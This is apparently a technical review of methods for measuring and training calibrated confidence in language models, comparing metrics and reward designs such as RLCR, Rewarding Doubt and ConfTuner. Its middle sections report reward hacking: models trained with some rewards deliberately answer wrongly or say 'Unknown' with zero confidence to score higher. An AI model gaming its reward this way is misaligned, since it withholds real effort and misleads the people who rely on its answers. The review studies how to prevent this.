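| Always 1, or always 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 1, by the toss of a coin | 0.50 |
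| Always 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Always 0.8 | 0.66 |
| A random number from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model can therefore score 0.75 by always stating the same number, which gives the user no information. Under cMFG*, it can score even higher if its intrinsic confidence covers a narrower range. If that confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, always stating 1 scores 0.8 and always stating 0.8 scores 0.9. cMFG* no longer penalises a model for a narrow range, but it also makes a high score much easier to get.

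Even an ideal model would score below 1, because estimating intrinsic confidence from 20 repeats introduces noise. If each repeat either supports or contradicts the sentence, and the true confidence values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average error is about 0.07. A model that always stated its true intrinsic confidence would therefore score about 0.93.

This changes how to read most published results. A model could score 0.6 by saying "90%" every time, so that score doesn't necessarily show even a modest improvement on chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.61 and 0.70, both score below what a model would earn over the full range by always stating a confidence of 0.5. The averages of 0.82 to 0.85 that Liu and colleagues report after RLMF training are above that baseline, roughly halfway to the practical ceiling of 0.93. The improvement is real, but smaller than it appears when measured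 from a score of 0.5.

These comparisons are only approximate, because the true baseline depends on how a model's intrinsic confidence is distributed on a particular test. An evaluator can find it exactly by replacing every stated confidence with 0.5, then with 1, and recalculating the score each time, which requires no new responses from the model. A rank correlation between expressed and intrinsic confidence is also useful. It is near zero for random numbers and undefined for a constant, so neither can be mistaken for confidence that tracks the model's uncertainty.

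### Why results at each level of confidence are needed

Liu and colleagues report some results by level of intrinsic confidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary reinforcement learning for faithfulness, without RLMF's adjustment for self-judgement. The training data was PopQA, a set of questions about people, films and books, and they also tested the model on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects. The table compares these results with the scores that a constant 0.5 would get.

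| Intrinsic confidence | Always 0.5 | Trained model, PopQA | Trained model, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
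| Average | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

On MMLU, the trained model and the constant have the same average, but the constant does well in the middle and badly at both ends, while the trained model is almost perfectly faithful when its confidence is high and does poorly when it is low. In the lowest-confidence row, the trained model's average gap is 0.41, which means it typically states a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5 for answers it would hardly ever repeat. This matters to a user who wants to be warned about shaky answers, and it shows in the first few rows of the table but not in the average. The model does better in those rows on PopQA, which it was trained on.

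In an even clearer case from the same paper, two versions of the model, trained on different selections of PopQA questions, both had an average faithfulness score of 0.75 over ten datasets. On PopQA, the first scored 0.62 and the second 0.87 where intrinsic confidence was between 0.2 and 0.3. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the first scored 0.90 and the second 0.78. Liu and colleagues found that the first was overconfident when its intrinsic confidence was low, and the second was underconfident when its intrinsic confidence was high. Faithfulness scores use the absolute gap between stated and intrinsic confidence, so they cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The evaluator also needs the average stated confidence at each level of intrinsic confidence. Liu and colleagues plot this in reliability diagrams with intrinsic confidence on the horizontal axis, so overconfidence appears above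 the diagonal instead of below it, as it would in a standard diagram.

Averaging over datasets can also hide odd results. Before reinforcement learning, the three Qwen3 models scored 0.06 or 0.07 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and between 0.50 and 0.68 on the other nine datasets. A model that always sounded certain would score this low only if its average intrinsic confidence were about 0.07, but even random guesses among four options would agree a quarter of the time. Either the models hedged heavily on answers in which they had high intrinsic confidence, or something went wrong in the measurement. With a different prompt, the same models scored 0.68 to 0.70. Leaving out ARC-Challenge raises Qwen3-8B's average before training from 0.54 to 0.59.

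Models that behave differently can also get similar total scores. Gani and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, with a much smaller model trained on its reasoning. When they estimated intrinsic confidence from token probabilities, the models scored 0.769 and 0.766 on graduate-level questions. Yet the smaller, less accurate model sounded more certain and had higher intrinsic confidence.

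### Which confidence the Brier score uses

The Brier score in the RLMF paper compares the model's accuracy with its intrinsic confidence, meaning how much its repeated answers agree. It does not use the confidence that the user sees.

The difference can be large. Suppose a model has an intrinsic confidence of 0.9 in every answer, is right 90% of the time, and always tells the user "50%". Its Brier score is 0.09 by intrinsic confidence and 0.25 by expressed confidence. Liu and colleagues include stated confidence and correctness in one of their training rewards, but the Brier scores in their main results cannot show whether the stated numbers became better calibrated to the facts. Their evidence for the claim that their method preserves factual calibration is about intrinsic confidence.

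The Brier score needs a baseline even as a measure of intrinsic confidence. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B had an average accuracy of 0.31 and an average Brier score of 0.33 over the ten datasets. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.31 would have given a better score, about 0.21. Agreement among this model's repeated answers therefore predicted correctness less well than a constant confidence would have.

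### Errors made by the judge

Most of these measures also depend on a language model to judge whether an answer is correct, whether two responses agree, or how confident a sentence sounds. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, a model that is always right and always states 100% confidence will appear to have an ECE of 0.05.

Judging how confident a sentence sounds is the least reliable of the three tasks. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues added hedges to 300 short answers and compared the judge's scores with survey ratings of how confident the same hedges sounded to people. The correlation was 0.67, the highest for any judge and prompt they tried. On 800 longer texts it was 0.68. With the earlier prompt from Yona and colleagues, the correlation on the short answers was only 0.21. Gani and colleagues used a newer judge and reached 0.88 on short answers. But even a judge with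 a correlation of 1 could rate every hedge 0.2 too high, which would shift every measured gap.

Prompts that look almost identical can set different scales. The RLMF paper by Liu and colleagues (2026) and the paper by Gani and colleagues both give the judge example sentences with ratings, and several of the sentences are the same. One says there is little chance that anyone other than a certain novelist directed a film. The RLMF paper rates it 0.829, which fits because the sentence expresses near certainty that the novelist was the director. Gani and colleagues rate it 0.129. A sentence about what is "likely" to play a key role in evolution gets 0.767 in one prompt and 0.267 in the other. The two papers' scores for hedged language are therefore not on the same scale, even where both use cMFG*. Stated numbers avoid this problem because software can read them directly.

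Studies also differ in how they treat a refusal to answer. Yona and colleagues excluded refusals, which removed about 1% of responses with an ordinary prompt and 10% with one that asked for hedging. The later judge prompts instead include an instruction to rate a refusal as fully decisive. Excluding refusals can inflate a model's faithfulness score if the model refuses the questions on which it would have been least faithful.

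### What an evaluation should report

- Accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC for the confidence that the user sees, with the Brier score of a constant equal to the accuracy.
- A reliability diagram with the number of answers in each bin, and the rule for placing values that fall on an edge.
- For faithfulness, cMFG* and the simple average, each beside the scores for always stating 0.5 and always stating 1 on the same responses.
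- Average expressed confidence and faithfulness at each level of intrinsic confidence, separately for each dataset.
- How the evaluator estimated intrinsic confidence, including the number of repeats and the sampling settings, and how much the scores would vary with a new sample.
- The share of responses left out because the model refused or broke the required format.
- The judge's average error against human labels, and its direction, for each task it performs.

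## Rewarding confidence against correct answers

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each completion. ECE and AUROC cannot provide one directly because they are computed over a set of answers. The squared error behind the Brier score can be computed for each answer, and on average it is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. Used alone, however, this penalty can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose.

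### Why a squared penalty favours the true probability

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, and the model states a confidence of q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence q affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 0.6, 0.28 if it states 0.8 and 0.40 if it states 1.0. Any answer is either right or wrong once written, so p is best read as the share of right answers among all the cases that the model cannot tell apart.

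A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Some natural penalties are not proper, such as the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the expected penalty at confidence q would be 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q, which is smallest at q = 1. The model would learn to report full confidence whenever its answer was more likely right than wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the method of Ma and colleagues also uses an absolute difference and so is not proper. That method measures the difference from a smoothed accuracy, which should weaken the incentive to report 0 or 1.

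The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also proper. It gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the expected score has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The squared penalty for a wrong answer is at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as q approaches 1. If the true probability is 0.9, stating 0.99 raises the expected squared penalty above its minimum by the same amount as stating 0.81, but raises the expected logarithmic penalty by nearly five times as much.

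### Adding a reward for correct answers

RLCR, which Damani and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, combines the squared penalty with the usual reward for correctness. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

R = a − (q − a)²

For the answer with a 60% chance, this gives:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
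|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correctness reward adds 0.6 to the average in every row, so it doesn't change which confidence is best. In general, an honest report earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be correct earns more on average than one that is less likely, as long as the model states its confidence honestly in both.

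### How a deliberate error can pay

Without the correctness reward, a model can get the highest reward by giving useless answers. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence now receives −0.24 on average. A model that deliberately writes a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 receives exactly 0, because its stated confidence matches the outcome perfectly.

Adding correctness to log loss does not solve the problem. The honest 60% answer earns 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07, which is less than the 0 that a deliberate error earns. The table compares the expected reward for honest answers under four reward functions, including a version of RLCR that doubles the squared penalty.

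| Chance of being right | Squared penalty alone | Correctness and log loss | Correctness and doubled squared penalty | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

With log loss, a deliberate error earns a higher reward than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below about 65%. The threshold is 50% with the doubled squared penalty, and RLCR has no such threshold.

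Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding the exploit. Let the reward for a right answer be λ, and let S(q, a) be the penalty from a proper scoring rule. The reward favours both accuracy and honest confidence if, for every p from 0 to 1:

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ

A right answer must never receive a lower reward than a wrong answer with the same stated confidence. If the chance of being right rises slightly, the best confidence to state rises too, but adjusting it barely changes the expected reward because the model was already stating the optimal confidence. The expected reward changes mainly because some probability has moved from the wrong outcome to the right one, so it rises only if the right outcome has the higher reward.

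For the squared penalty, the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, at stated confidence p, is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. This difference is never more than 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is enough to cover it. For log loss, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite reward is enough. At a stated confidence of 0.1, correctness plus log loss gives −1.30 for a right answer and −0.11 for a wrong one, so the model scores higher by getting the problem wrong. The correctness reward must be large enough to cover the difference even when the penalty is bounded, as the doubled squared penalty shows.

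RLCR only just meets the condition. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so at a confidence of 0 they earn the same. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on models that use tools, warns that this overlap may make learning sensitive to the training data. One remedy it tests is to multiply the squared penalty by a third. An answer with a 10% chance of being right, given with a stated confidence of 10%, then earns 0.07 on average instead of 0.01, but errors in confidence are penalized only a third as much.

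### Does the exploit appear in real training?

Damani and colleagues first compared RLCR's reward with correctness plus log loss on an artificial task. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of 0. With correctness plus log loss, the model gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was almost perfect. With RLCR's reward, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

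They also trained a model on real questions, using a reward that combined correctness with log loss, and found no sign of the exploit. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% under RLCR. But the test questions came with all the evidence needed, while two-thirds of the training questions lacked some of it. The test could have missed a model that used the exploit only on the harder questions, where evidence was missing.

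Tan and colleagues looked for that pattern by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, with many rewards and splitting the results by difficulty. The table shows accuracy on hard BigMath problems, easy problems from the harder DeepMath-103K, and easy and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed at random.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
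|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Squared penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and doubled squared penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| RLCR's reward | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

On the altered HotpotQA, training with log loss reduced the model's accuracy by about two-thirds on easy questions and nine-tenths on hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled squared penalty, which has the lower threshold, reduced accuracy less.

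The model mostly kept trying on hard BigMath problems, even though they are far below both thresholds. Training can reinforce a deliberate error only if the model happens to produce one with low enough confidence, and the calculation of expected rewards does not account for this. Tan and colleagues leave when the exploit appears to future work, so one healthy run with log loss does not prove that log loss is safe.

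Limiting the stated confidence and shrinking the penalty can make log loss safe. Tan and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 1/ln 202, about 0.19, which satisfies the condition for any confidence above 1/203. Accuracy on every dataset then stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness.

Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. Another of their rewards, a hybrid of the squared penalty and log loss, satisfies it everywhere, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was only 33.1%. On hard questions, this hybrid rewards honest effort about half as much as RLCR does. That may be too weak an incentive for the model to learn from, even though answering as well as possible is still the best policy.

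Tan and colleagues also designed families of proper rewards that penalize either overconfidence or underconfidence less heavily. All have the same ideal policy, but the trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. The main exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses broke the required format. The squared penalty treats both directions equally, so it is a sensible default unless one kind of error is clearly worse for users.

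### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues ran their main experiments on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight passages. A third of the questions had both of the relevant passages, a third had one and a third had neither, so there were many that the model could not answer reliably. They trained another model on 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers, which a program could check with few mistakes.

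The baselines for RLCR were the untrained base model, RLVR, and RLVR with a second model trained as a classifier to supply confidence scores. Of the methods tested for adding confidence to RLVR's answers, the classifier was the best calibrated on HotpotQA. The other test sets were SimpleQA, TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA, GPQA, MATH-500 and GSM8K.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
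|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The difference in HotpotQA accuracy is well within the margin of error of about three percentage points. RLCR therefore corrected most of the miscalibration with little or no loss of accuracy, and without a second model.

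The averages over the six other sets hide large differences. For comparison, the last column below gives the calculated Brier score of a model that always states its accuracy on that test as its confidence.

| Test set | RLCR accuracy | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | Brier score, RLCR | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
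| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

RLCR's confidence clearly beats the constant only on TriviaQA. The comparison is harsh, because nobody knows a model's accuracy on a new subject in advance. RLCR's confidence is far too high on SimpleQA and far too low on CommonsenseQA. The model has learned to express doubt and can partly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but its confidence poorly reflects how hard an unfamiliar subject is for it. RLVR looks better on CommonsenseQA only because it always states near certainty and happens to be right about nine times in ten there.

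RLCR's advantage over a classifier was smaller in mathematics. After training on Big-Math, RLCR and RLVR had almost the same accuracy on three mathematics tests (72.7% and 72.9%), but RLCR's ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR. A classifier on RLVR's answers also had an ECE of 0.10, and it was better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). A supervised warm-up before RLCR closed the AUROC gap. On five datasets in other subjects, RLCR's ECE was 0.25 and RLVR's was 0.49.

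RLCR also improved calibration in other models, but by different amounts. Training OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA gave an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with RLVR. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36, so most of the error remained even on the kind of question used in training. On other subjects, RLCR reduced that model's ECE from 0.29 to 0.17.

### The reward matters more than the written analysis

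RLCR uses a different reward from RLVR and also asks the model to write about its uncertainty before giving a numerical confidence. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA models with and without the written analysis.

| Model | Written analysis | Tokens per answer | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
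| RLCR | no | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLVR | yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLVR | no | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. Without any analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09, while asking the RLVR model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A developer could leave the analysis out and save more than half of the tokens on HotpotQA.

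Both RLCR rows come from the same model, which wrote analyses throughout its training, so the comparison cannot show how well RLCR would work if the model never practised writing them. A separate test suggests that the analyses contain useful information. The researchers trained classifiers to predict correctness from RLCR's responses, with the stated confidence removed, and compared them with classifiers trained on RLVR's responses. The analyses helped the classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. With 7 billion parameters, the two kinds did about equally well, presumably because a larger model can find the weak points in a solution by itself.

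### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to stop the reward from affecting the answer. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, let the model answer first, then treat the answer as fixed and train only the tokens of its confidence. The method, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues also presented at ICLR 2026, works like this:

1. The model answers a question, and a program checks the answer.
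2. The model states a confidence from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10.
3. The program limits the result to between 0.001 and 0.999, so that it never takes the logarithm of zero.
4. The reward is the logarithm of the confidence if the answer is right, and the logarithm of 1 minus the confidence if it is wrong, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

The paper's formula for wrong answers has a minimum where it needs a maximum, so a confidence of 10 would still produce the logarithm of zero. Anyone implementing the method should follow the written description of the limits instead.

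Because the model can choose from only 11 numbers, the logarithmic reward makes full confidence hard to justify. Before rescaling, a wrong answer lowers the reward by 2.3 at a confidence of 9 and by 6.9 at 10, while a right answer scores only about 0.1 higher at 10 than at 9. Stating 10 therefore gives a higher expected reward than stating 9 only if the answer has at least about a 98% chance of being right. Under a squared penalty, the threshold would be 95%.

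Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA and compared it with other ways of getting confidence from the same model.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Separate classifier on the model's activations | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

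The trained model generates only one answer but gets better results than ten repeated answers. Other models also improved greatly but were less well calibrated, with an ECE after training of 0.09 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B.

The results on new subjects were mixed. Without further training, the Llama model's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.45 to 0.11, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, ECE stayed about the same (0.28 before and 0.29 after), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Training on questions with several right answers, where the model gives a confidence for each answer, lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.08.

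This design removes the incentive for deliberate errors. The answer is already right or wrong when the reward applies, so the model can only improve its score by judging that answer better. Training could still change the answers by accident, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence, but nothing rewards the model for making them worse. Accuracy on TriviaQA did not change. Because the reward applies only to the confidence, Bani-Harouni and colleagues could use a log loss that would be dangerous if it applied to the whole response.

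The drawback is that the model does not learn to answer better. A developer who wants both has to train for accuracy first, and Damani and colleagues found that this can work less well than RLCR, which trains both together. They applied the squared penalty to only the analysis and the confidence of their RLVR model. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but ECE was 0.08 and AUROC only 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. When they applied the same penalty to the whole response, the model began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. They suspect that RLVR leaves too little variety in a model's responses for later training to work well.

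A newer comparison is more favourable to separate training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with both methods, starting Rewarding Doubt from an RLVR model. They tested each on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions.

| Method | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other questions | ECE | AUROC |
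|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 43.9% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.17 | 0.81 | 43.7% | 0.24 | 0.70 |

RLCR was slightly better calibrated on the subject it was trained on, and Rewarding Doubt was better calibrated on other subjects. Neither was less accurate than RLVR. Ma and colleagues derive a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration within individual updates. These results offer some reassurance that this conflict need not lower the model's final accuracy.

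### Getting the same incentive without reinforcement learning

If the answer is fixed, training does not have to sample a confidence and reward it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, read the probability that the model gives to every possible confidence number and calculate the expected squared error directly. Let rᵢ be the probability of stating i on a scale from 0 to N, and let a again be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

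loss = Σ rᵢ × (a − i/N)²

Suppose a model has answered wrongly and would state 90% confidence with probability 0.7 and 40% with probability 0.3. Its loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.615. Training shifts probability from 90% towards lower numbers, and for a right answer it would shift probability towards higher ones. Li and colleagues prove that, over many answers the model cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the number nearest to the fraction that are correct. The reason is the same as for the ordinary Brier score.

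Two earlier methods, both from 2024, had the same goal but were more laborious. SaySelf, by Xu and colleagues, samples many responses to each question to create confidence labels, trains the model to imitate these labels, and then applies reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. LACIE, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, uses a second model as a listener to judge how confident a response sounds, and trains the first model to prefer right answers that sound confident and wrong answers that sound unsure.

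Li and colleagues retrained SaySelf and LACIE on HotpotQA to compare them with ConfTuner. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, expected calibration error on that dataset was 0.48 before training, 0.34 with SaySelf, 0.30 with LACIE and 0.04 with ConfTuner. LACIE also reduced the model's accuracy from 36.2% to 18.5%. ConfTuner needed one response to each of 2,000 questions, while SaySelf's training data required 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions.

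ConfTuner's results depended heavily on the model. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four datasets that were not in the training.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Even on HotpotQA, the Qwen model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42 after training. Some models also became less accurate. The Llama model lost between 0.4 and 4.4 percentage points on each of the five datasets, and Ministral lost 5.7 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. Leaving the answer out of the reward removes the incentive to answer wrongly, but developers still have to check whether training has accidentally reduced accuracy.

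ConfTuner's great advantage is that it takes little computation to train. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors, while each Rewarding Doubt run took seven days on one processor of the same type, though on different data. ConfTuner suits a developer who is satisfied with a model's answers and only wants better-calibrated confidence. RLCR makes more sense when the model also needs to learn to solve the problems. No study so far has directly compared ConfTuner with either reinforcement learning method.

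### When a model hardly ever states low confidence

Even a good reward can only act on confidence levels that the model produces. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B and two other models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards or away from each confidence number in proportion to how often the model states it. Suppose a model states 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.5 in the other 1%, and its answers are right half the time. The push towards 0.5 is then about 25 times weaker than if the model used the two numbers equally often. ConfTuner avoids the noise of sampling, but its loss has the same weakness because it also weights each number by the model's probability of stating it.

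When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its confidence stayed clustered at a few high values. Between an easier and a harder mathematics test, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Damani and colleagues found a much wider spread on HotpotQA, where they had removed evidence from most of the training questions. Training on many questions that the model can't answer may help widen the spread, although the two studies also used different models.

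Wang and colleagues' own solution is a short stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is the average of the success rate on that question and the answer's score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The training set has the same number of examples for each target, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning from correct responses only.

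Starting RLCR from this stage lowered its ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other questions, and slightly raised accuracy on both. The supervised stage alone gave an ECE of 0.14 on mathematics and 0.25 on other questions. But on the other questions it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the untrained model did, with an AUROC of 0.61 against 0.66. Adding RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.71.

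## Rewarding the model for judging itself accurately

RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner all require an answer key. Other researchers have tried to avoid this by rewarding the model for being confident. This can improve the answers, at least for a while, but a wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one given with equal confidence. RLMF instead has the model predict how well it has reported its confidence, and gives a good completion more weight if that prediction was accurate.

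### Rewarding confidence directly

Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF) treats the response with the most confident answer as the best one. It comes from van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. They have a model write ten responses to each question, starting each with a different one of its ten most likely first tokens. For every token of the final answer, they take the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely options, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give 0.85. They rank the responses by their average difference. They then train a second model to predict the rankings and use its scores as the reward.

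In the results below, confidence means the probability of the answer's tokens, since the models did not state any.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |

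According to van Niekerk and colleagues, the method mainly helps poorly calibrated models. But Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) fell only because its accuracy rose. A model with 58.6% accuracy and 100% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0.41, which is about what Qwen had after training. The largest improvement was Gemma's on ARC Easy, where only 3% of its answers were wrong. Overconfidence can explain at most 0.03 of its original ECE of 0.16, so the model was mostly underconfident, and a reward for confidence corrects that.

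Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) presented at ICLR 2026 in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, is simpler. It keeps GRPO but replaces the reward for a correct answer with the model's self-certainty. This measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. For a completion of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens:

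self-certainty = −(1 / (T × V)) × Σ ln(V × p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to one vocabulary token at one position, and the sum covers every vocabulary token at every position. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached when the reward used the correct answers. Although this training included no programming problems, the model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%. It fell to 8.5% when the reward used the correct answers.

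These gains may not last. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three base models with self-certainty and two similar rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, and some runs collapsed. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B gave 291 right answers on MATH-500, 260 of them in the required format. After 20 steps it gave 289, with 288 in the required format, so the early gain came from better formatting. After 40 steps the total was 235 according to the paper's summary figure, or 261 when its breakdown by format is added up, and both are lower than before training.

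Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. A base model often rambles and fails to finish its answer, so some extra confidence helps. With further training, the model used words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind, less than half as often, and it settled on its first idea too soon. Models that had already learned to follow instructions were more certain from the start and gained little or nothing. One specialised mathematics model kept improving, perhaps because its first ideas were usually good.

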